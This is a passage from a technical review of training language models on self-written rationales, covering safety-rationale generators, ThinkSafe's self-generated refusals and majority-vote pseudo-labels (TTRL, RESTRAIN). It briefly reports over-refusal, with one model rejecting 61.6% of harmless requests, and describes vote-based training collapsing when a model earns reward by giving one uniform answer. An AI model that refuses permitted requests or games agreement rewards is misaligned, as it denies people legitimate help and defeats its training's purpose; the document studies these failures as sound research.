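Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested whether stronger generators produce safer learners. They paired seven generators of up to 70 billion parameters with six learners of up to 14 billion. Larger generators wrote fewer harmful replies to the training requests, but their learners were not proportionally safer, and some weaker generators produced safer learners. A weak generator could still seriously damage a learner's other skills. Qwen2.5-14B lost 48% to 57% of its general performance after training on rationales from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

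*EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer pattern with a single learner, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It learned better from smaller reasoning models than from larger ones, though only down to a certain size. It learned poorly from a 7-billion-parameter generator even after a judge had removed the harmful replies, so filtering did not make up for weak reasoning. The test used only 250 prompts, and the wider comparison by Pathmanathan and Huang did not confirm that the size gap between generator and learner predicts the result.

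Part of the explanation may be that the learner kept some of its old behaviour, whichever model wrote the rationales. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful request and found that many requests that had drawn an unsafe reply drew safe ones more than half the time. With unsafe replies, the learner's internal state was closer to what it had been before safety training. Choosing the reply whose state was furthest from that earlier one cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, but it also lowered GSM8K scores by 7.6% and MMLU scores by 11.4%.

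In *ThinkSafe*, by Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), the learner writes its own safety rationales, without an outside generator. When a request is harmful, the researchers tell the model so and instruct it to refuse. They delete this instruction before training, much as STaR deletes its hint. A separate judge, Llama Guard 3, removes unsafe results. In the table, the error rate is the average of three rates of harmful replies and the rate of refusing harmless requests. Reasoning is the average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

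| Training of Qwen3 | Errors, 0.6B (%) | Reasoning, 0.6B (%) | Errors, 1.7B (%) | Reasoning, 1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 45.0 | 35.3 | 64.9 |
| Refusals without reasoning | 43.9 | 40.6 | 35.4 | 64.0 |
| SafeChain, larger generator | 45.3 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 60.9 |
| STAR-1, larger generator with rules | 41.9 | 41.7 | 25.6 | 65.0 |
| ThinkSafe, self-generated | 29.7 | 44.0 | 17.4 | 64.4 |

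After training on refusals without reasoning, the 1.7B model rejected 61.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 2.0% after ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe's advantage over larger generators is harder to interpret because STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, and SafeChain, which uses the same requests as ThinkSafe, lacks the instruction to refuse.

Lee and colleagues explain the preserved reasoning ability with a short calculation. Let p be the learner's original distribution of replies to a request, α the share of them that the judge accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any other distribution q of acceptable replies,

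$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{+})$$

If the judge accepts a quarter of the learner's replies, the unavoidable divergence is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. Text from another generator adds the last term, which is zero only when q equals p⁺. ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse can also add some divergence. The formula measures how far the training text departs from what the learner would normally generate, and a small departure doesn't guarantee a safe model.

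A learner can become safer than its teacher. In *EOPSA* (2026), which applies on-policy self-distillation to safety, Qwen3-1.7B's safety gain was 137% of that of the privileged copy that taught it, and Qwen3-4B's was 103%.

For safety data, a generator's behavior can matter more than its capability. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write their advice data because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they wanted to remove. They didn't report training on data from both models, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

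They compared two ways of filtering the dilemmas. Selecting responses with a preference model, which scores how good a reply seems overall, worked even worse than using a language model to check whether Claude had resisted the temptation. They think the preference model was poor at judging proper conduct in such situations. Pathmanathan and Huang used the same judge, Llama Guard 3, to filter the data, supply the reward and score the final tests. Any blind spot in that judge would affect the training and also hide the resulting failures from the evaluation.

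## Training without reference answers

Deliberative alignment does not need reference answers because a judge compares each reply with written rules. Such rules cannot be used to determine where someone was born or the solution to an equation, so training on these questions without reference answers has to rely on the model's own answers.

Wei and colleagues tried this with InstructRAG by leaving the reference answer out of the generator's prompt. The generator had to find an answer in the documents and explain it, and the learner trained on whatever the generator wrote. The table gives scores in percent.

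| What the generator saw | PopQA, fine-tuned | ASQA, fine-tuned | PopQA, prompted | ASQA, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and reference answer | 66.2 | 47.6 | 64.2 | 44.7 |
| Documents only | 65.2 | 46.4 | 64.0 | 44.5 |

The losses after fine-tuning are each only about half a standard error. Training on rationales written without the answers also beat training on reference answers alone, which gave 61.0% on PopQA and 43.8% on ASQA, although string matching favours the longer outputs.

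Many of these rationales must have been wrong. Before training, the same model answered 62.3% of PopQA's test questions correctly when given the documents. If it did about as well on the training questions, more than a third of its rationales missed the reference answer. The learner scored about a point lower with these rationales.

Wei and colleagues suggest that InstructRAG could run with no supervision at all, but their test was easy. The retrieved documents contained the answer for 68.7% of PopQA questions and 82.2% of ASQA questions, so they often supplied the answer, though it was not marked. The researchers did not report the same test on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the documents contained the answer for only 40.7% of questions. The generator was the instruction-following version of Llama 3, which had already learned from human data. It wrote its rationales only once, so its mistakes could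 not build up over several rounds.

### Majority votes as labels

A mathematics problem doesn't come with documents that contain the answer, so researchers usually sample several answers and treat the most common one as correct. They call this answer a pseudo-label.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives five independent votes, each correct with probability p. The majority is correct with probability

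$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

The majority of five independent votes is correct 68% of the time if each vote has a 0.6 probability of being correct, and 32% of the time if that probability is 0.4. With 25 votes, the gap widens to about 85% and 15%. Voting therefore improves accuracy when a model is usually right and reduces it when the model is usually wrong.

In practice, the votes all come from one model with the same gaps and errors in its knowledge, so they tend to be right or wrong together. A model that is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half has an overall accuracy of 60%, as before. But a majority vote of five answers is right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second, which averages to 58%, slightly worse than a single answer.

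Voting works better on open-ended questions because wrong answers can vary widely. If a model gives the correct number 30% of the time and spreads its errors over dozens of other numbers, the correct one will usually get the most votes. Voting fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the correct one.

### Early results with PaLM

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023, first released in 2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues trained Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM without reference answers. The model wrote 32 rationales for each training question, and the researchers kept every rationale that ended in the majority answer. They then fine-tuned PaLM on a mixture of these rationales and the majority answers without rationales. People supplied the questions and a few worked examples for the prompt.

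The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. The last column is for UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters.

| Test | PaLM, one answer | PaLM, vote | UL2, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 → 73.5 | 74.4 → 82.1 | 6.4 → 7.9 |
| DROP (numerical questions about a passage) | 70.6 → 76.2 | 78.2 → 83.0 | 16.8 → 18.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 → 88.3 | 88.7 → 89.8 | 54.7 → 54.9 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 86.4 → 93.0 | 90.0 → 94.4 | 54.0 → 55.2 |
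| ANLI-A2 (whether one text implies another) | 58.9 → 65.3 | 64.5 → 66.5 | 37.4 → 38.1 |
| ANLI-A3 (same task) | 60.6 → 67.3 | 63.4 → 67.9 | 36.8 → 37.4 |

On GSM8K, a single answer from the trained PaLM was almost as accurate as a majority vote over PaLM's answers before training. Much of the gain came from the rationales, since training on the majority answers alone raised single-answer accuracy only from 56.5% to 61.6%.

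UL2 gained little. It was close to guessing on ANLI, which has three options, and solved few GSM8K problems, so its votes carried little information. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but UL2 also has a different architecture. Training on the large PaLM's rationales raised an eight-billion-parameter PaLM from 5.0% to 33.4% on GSM8K, and a 62-billion-parameter one from 29.7% to 57.4%, slightly above the original large model. The obstacle for these two smaller models was evidently writing good rationales rather than learning from them.

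### Reinforcement learning on votes, and collapse

TTRL (Zuo et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning and updates the votes as the model changes. It trains on the test questions without their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects results from several such experiments. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three mathematics tests from 35.3% to 65.0%. Reinforcement learning with reference answers reached 62.0%, but that model had trained on other problems, so the comparison favours TTRL.

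Rewarding agreement gives the highest reward when every attempt has the same answer, right or wrong, so a model could earn it by answering "0" to everything. Training then can't undo the mistake, because GRPO stalls when every attempt earns the same reward.

Shafayat and colleagues reported in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that training on votes can improve a model and then make it collapse. As precautions, they proposed collecting the votes once, before training starts, so the model can't change its labels by giving more uniform answers, and training only on questions where the model's answers mostly agree.

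Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, found both precautions too weak. When they sampled 64 answers to each of a set of competition problems, small majorities were often wrong, and the correct answer frequently appeared among the minority. RESTRAIN therefore makes three changes to GRPO:

1. Every distinct answer counts as a possible label, with a weight that grows with its share of the votes. If ten attempts split five, three and two, the second and third answers still have some influence.
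2. If even the largest group of votes falls below a threshold, the method assumes that all the attempts are wrong. It sets their rewards to zero and subtracts a fixed penalty from each, which makes all of them less likely.
3. Questions on which the original model disagreed with itself get less weight throughout training.

The table gives average accuracy in percent after training on about 14,000 competition problems. OctoThinker is an eight-billion-parameter model derived from Llama. The middle column leaves out the two science tests.

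| Training | Qwen3-4B, six tests | Qwen3-4B, four mathematics tests | OctoThinker, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 34.3 | 19.2 |
| TTRL | 42.2 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| Only questions with high agreement | 42.8 | 40.4 | not reported |
| Votes fixed in advance | 43.1 | 40.7 | 32.8 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 46.1 | 35.8 |
| Reference answers | 51.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |

With the Qwen model, RESTRAIN nearly matched training on reference answers overall across the six tests. This was because of its results on the science tests, especially the science part of MMLU, where it scored 80.9%, compared with 73.7% for training on reference answers. On mathematics, the subject of the training problems, RESTRAIN achieved about 80% of the gain from training on reference answers, while TTRL achieved about 39%.

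On a separate set of 5,000 model-written problems, Yu and colleagues also used answers from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B as labels. The base model reached 53.0% with those labels and 49.5% with RESTRAIN, which uses the model's own answers.

### Pseudo-labels compared with reference answers

Ordinary fine-tuning with votes as labels can work almost as well as with reference answers when the model starts from good rationales. Zhong and colleagues ran one round of ReST-EM with each kind of label, sampling ten solutions per question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

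| Qwen2.5 model and test | Before | Reference answers | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MedQA | 38.1 | 41.6 | 40.5 |
| 3B, MedQA | 49.0 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| 7B, MedQA | 62.5 | 64.2 | 64.6 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 64.0 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 77.2 | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 83.9 | 88.2 | 87.0 |

The average gain was 4.7 points with reference answers and 3.9 with votes. Most of that difference comes from the 3B model on MedQA, where the gain was 3.5 points smaller with votes.

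As in the researchers' other comparisons, the starting models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's rationales. For MedQA, the researchers had used the reference answers to remove every question DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, so even the "unlabelled" questions were ones a strong model could answer.

The first stage strongly affected later gains. In another experiment, the 3B model wrote its own initial rationales, guided by three from DeepSeek-R1. It started at 48.7% on MedQA, and a round of ReST-EM raised this only to 49.8%, even with reference answers to filter its solutions. When the initial rationales came from DeepSeek-R1, the same round raised the score from 49.0% to 55.2%, so models with nearly equal starting scores can differ widely in how much they gain from their own text.

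### Why wrong votes can still help

A model can improve by training on labels that are often wrong. In the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, the majority answer, which served as the label, was correct for only about a third of the training questions at the start. They argue that this works because each training step adds up the changes computed from many questions and applies the total to one shared set of weights. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The other questions can therefore outweigh a wrong label, provided the errors don't all push the model in the same direction.

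They split the update from majority votes into two parts, one along the update that reference answers would give and one at right angles to it. The first part changes only the size of the step. The second sends training off course. Let R be its length relative to the update from reference answers. If ε is the share of the B questions with a wrong majority, and the individual errors are about as large as the individual correct gradients, then

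$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

ρ_g measures how closely the correct gradients of different questions align, and ρ_e measures the same for the errors. Both are zero when the directions are unrelated. If the first part keeps its full size, with ε = 0.4 and ρ_g = 0.02, the update turns away from the right direction by the following angles.

| Errors | 256 questions | 10,000 questions |
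|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | 14° | 3° |
| As aligned as the correct gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) | 24° | 22° |

Unrelated errors largely cancel in a big enough batch, however common they are. Errors with a shared direction don't.

Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients of Qwen3-4B. On questions where the majority answer was correct, the correct gradients had an alignment of about 0.02. The voting errors had an alignment of at most 0.0004, no more than they would expect from random rewards. Across five models from two families, they estimated a cosine of about 1 between the average update from votes and the average update from reference answers, so the two updates point in nearly the same direction.

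They then corrupted reference labels on purpose. Suppose a fraction ε of the rewards flips at random between 0 and 1. A reward r then has an expected value of

$$(1-\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon(1-r)=(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$$

GRPO removes the constant ε when it subtracts the group average, leaving the original signal at reduced strength (60% for ε = 0.2). In Qwen3-1.7B, flipping a fifth of the rewards at random left the direction unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct answers lost their reward and the shortest incorrect ones gained it, cut the cosine with the original direction to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31% of the rewards, the cosine was −0.13, and training would have moved the model slightly away from correct answers.

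The gap between training on votes and training on reference answers was wider in full training runs than in single updates. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised Qwen3-4B's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, and training on reference answers had raised it by 26.2. But training on votes mostly taught the model to give the answer it already favoured. Its accuracy when 64 answers were put to a vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on reference answers.

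Training corrected some of the model's wrong majority answers. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems and right on the other 68. Afterwards it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, and wrong on only 3 of the 68. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others.

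The runs lasted 26 steps, which is too short to rule out a later collapse. They also used a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even with meaningless rewards. The errors of successive steps shared a small component, so they built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

These measurements complicate the advice to fix the votes in advance. Fixed votes protect against a model that drifts towards uniform answers, but they slow learning. At step 20, votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, with a correct majority on 33% of questions, compared with 35% for fresh votes. Yet they provided only 63% of the useful part of the update, while fresh votes provided 98%.

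### Self-distillation without answers

On-policy self-distillation can also work without reference answers. Gkountouras and colleagues build a consensus from the model's own solutions and give it to the copy of the model that scores the attempts. If the consensus is wrong, the copy may steer every token towards the mistake, whereas a wrong vote in TTRL affects a single reward for the whole attempt.

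A gain from this kind of training is weak evidence that the consensus was right, because Qwen3-1.7B also improved in the earlier controls where the copy saw a wrong answer or no reference.

### How strong the model has to be

Whether label-free training works depends on the model's ability relative to the questions, and there is no single accuracy above which it works. PaLM could solve most of its training problems and gained a lot, while UL2 could solve few and gained little. But Qwen3-4B also gained a lot, even though its majority answer was correct on only a third of its questions. A model with a low starting score can still improve if some of its attempts succeed and the failed ones have little in common.

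Results collected by Wilson and colleagues show that the choice of training questions may matter a lot. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained as much from training on votes for MATH problems as it did from reference answers. Qwen3-14B, which started with a higher score but trained on harder competition problems, achieved only about 55% of the gain from reference answers. Votes raised its MATH-500 score from about 52% to 71%, while reference answers raised it to 86.5%. Difficulty doesn't explain every difference, however. When Yu and colleagues used TTRL to train two models on the same competition problems, OctoThinker achieved 56% of the gain from reference answers and the stronger Qwen3-4B only 31%.

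Errors become entrenched when a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions. Wilson and colleagues expect this problem with widely held misconceptions and when a model sees the same questions repeatedly. A physics student who believes that heavy objects fall faster will repeat the mistake throughout a chapter, and more practice problems won't help. Checking against reference answers is most useful in these cases, which are also where voting looks most convincing, because the model's attempts agree.

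### Tasks that people cannot check

One reason to study training without labels, according to Yu and colleagues, is that people may one day want models to work on questions that no person can answer. Some pseudo-labels work even for questions without a short final answer. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) used no human preferences to train an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to judge which of two responses about an image is better.

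For questions with short answers, the researchers paired the majority answer with a different one. For descriptions, they had the model write a response and then damage it, for example by changing modern skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys into colonial buildings of 10 to 15. They counted the original as better because the model had deliberately made the other version worse. The model then wrote a rationale and a verdict for each pair, and the researchers kept the rationale only if the verdict was correct whichever response came first. After four rounds of training, the model's average over three categories of VL-RewardBench, which tests how well models judge responses, rose from 38% to 54%, level with a 90-billion-parameter Llama model.

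The method needs the original description only to be better than the damaged one, not entirely right, but it may not be better on every point. If the buildings really have 12 storeys, the damaged version is closer to the truth on that point, and the judge learns to prefer the error in the original. The judge is also trained only on faults that the model can insert. On a second benchmark, its safety score rose only slightly, from 31.7% to 32.9%.

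Lin and colleagues could measure all this because the benchmarks have labels that people wrote or checked, as do those in every other experiment in this section. Without reference answers for testing, researchers would not have known that UL2 hardly improved, or when to stop a run that was about to collapse.

Agreement among a model's answers can't replace reference answers. In one run by Wilson and colleagues, which used reference answers as its reward, the average share of answers that agreed with the majority rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps, but the majority was correct on 34% of questions at the start and 37% at the end. Someone who could see only the votes would have seen agreement rise steadily, but couldn't have known that the majority was still wrong on most questions.
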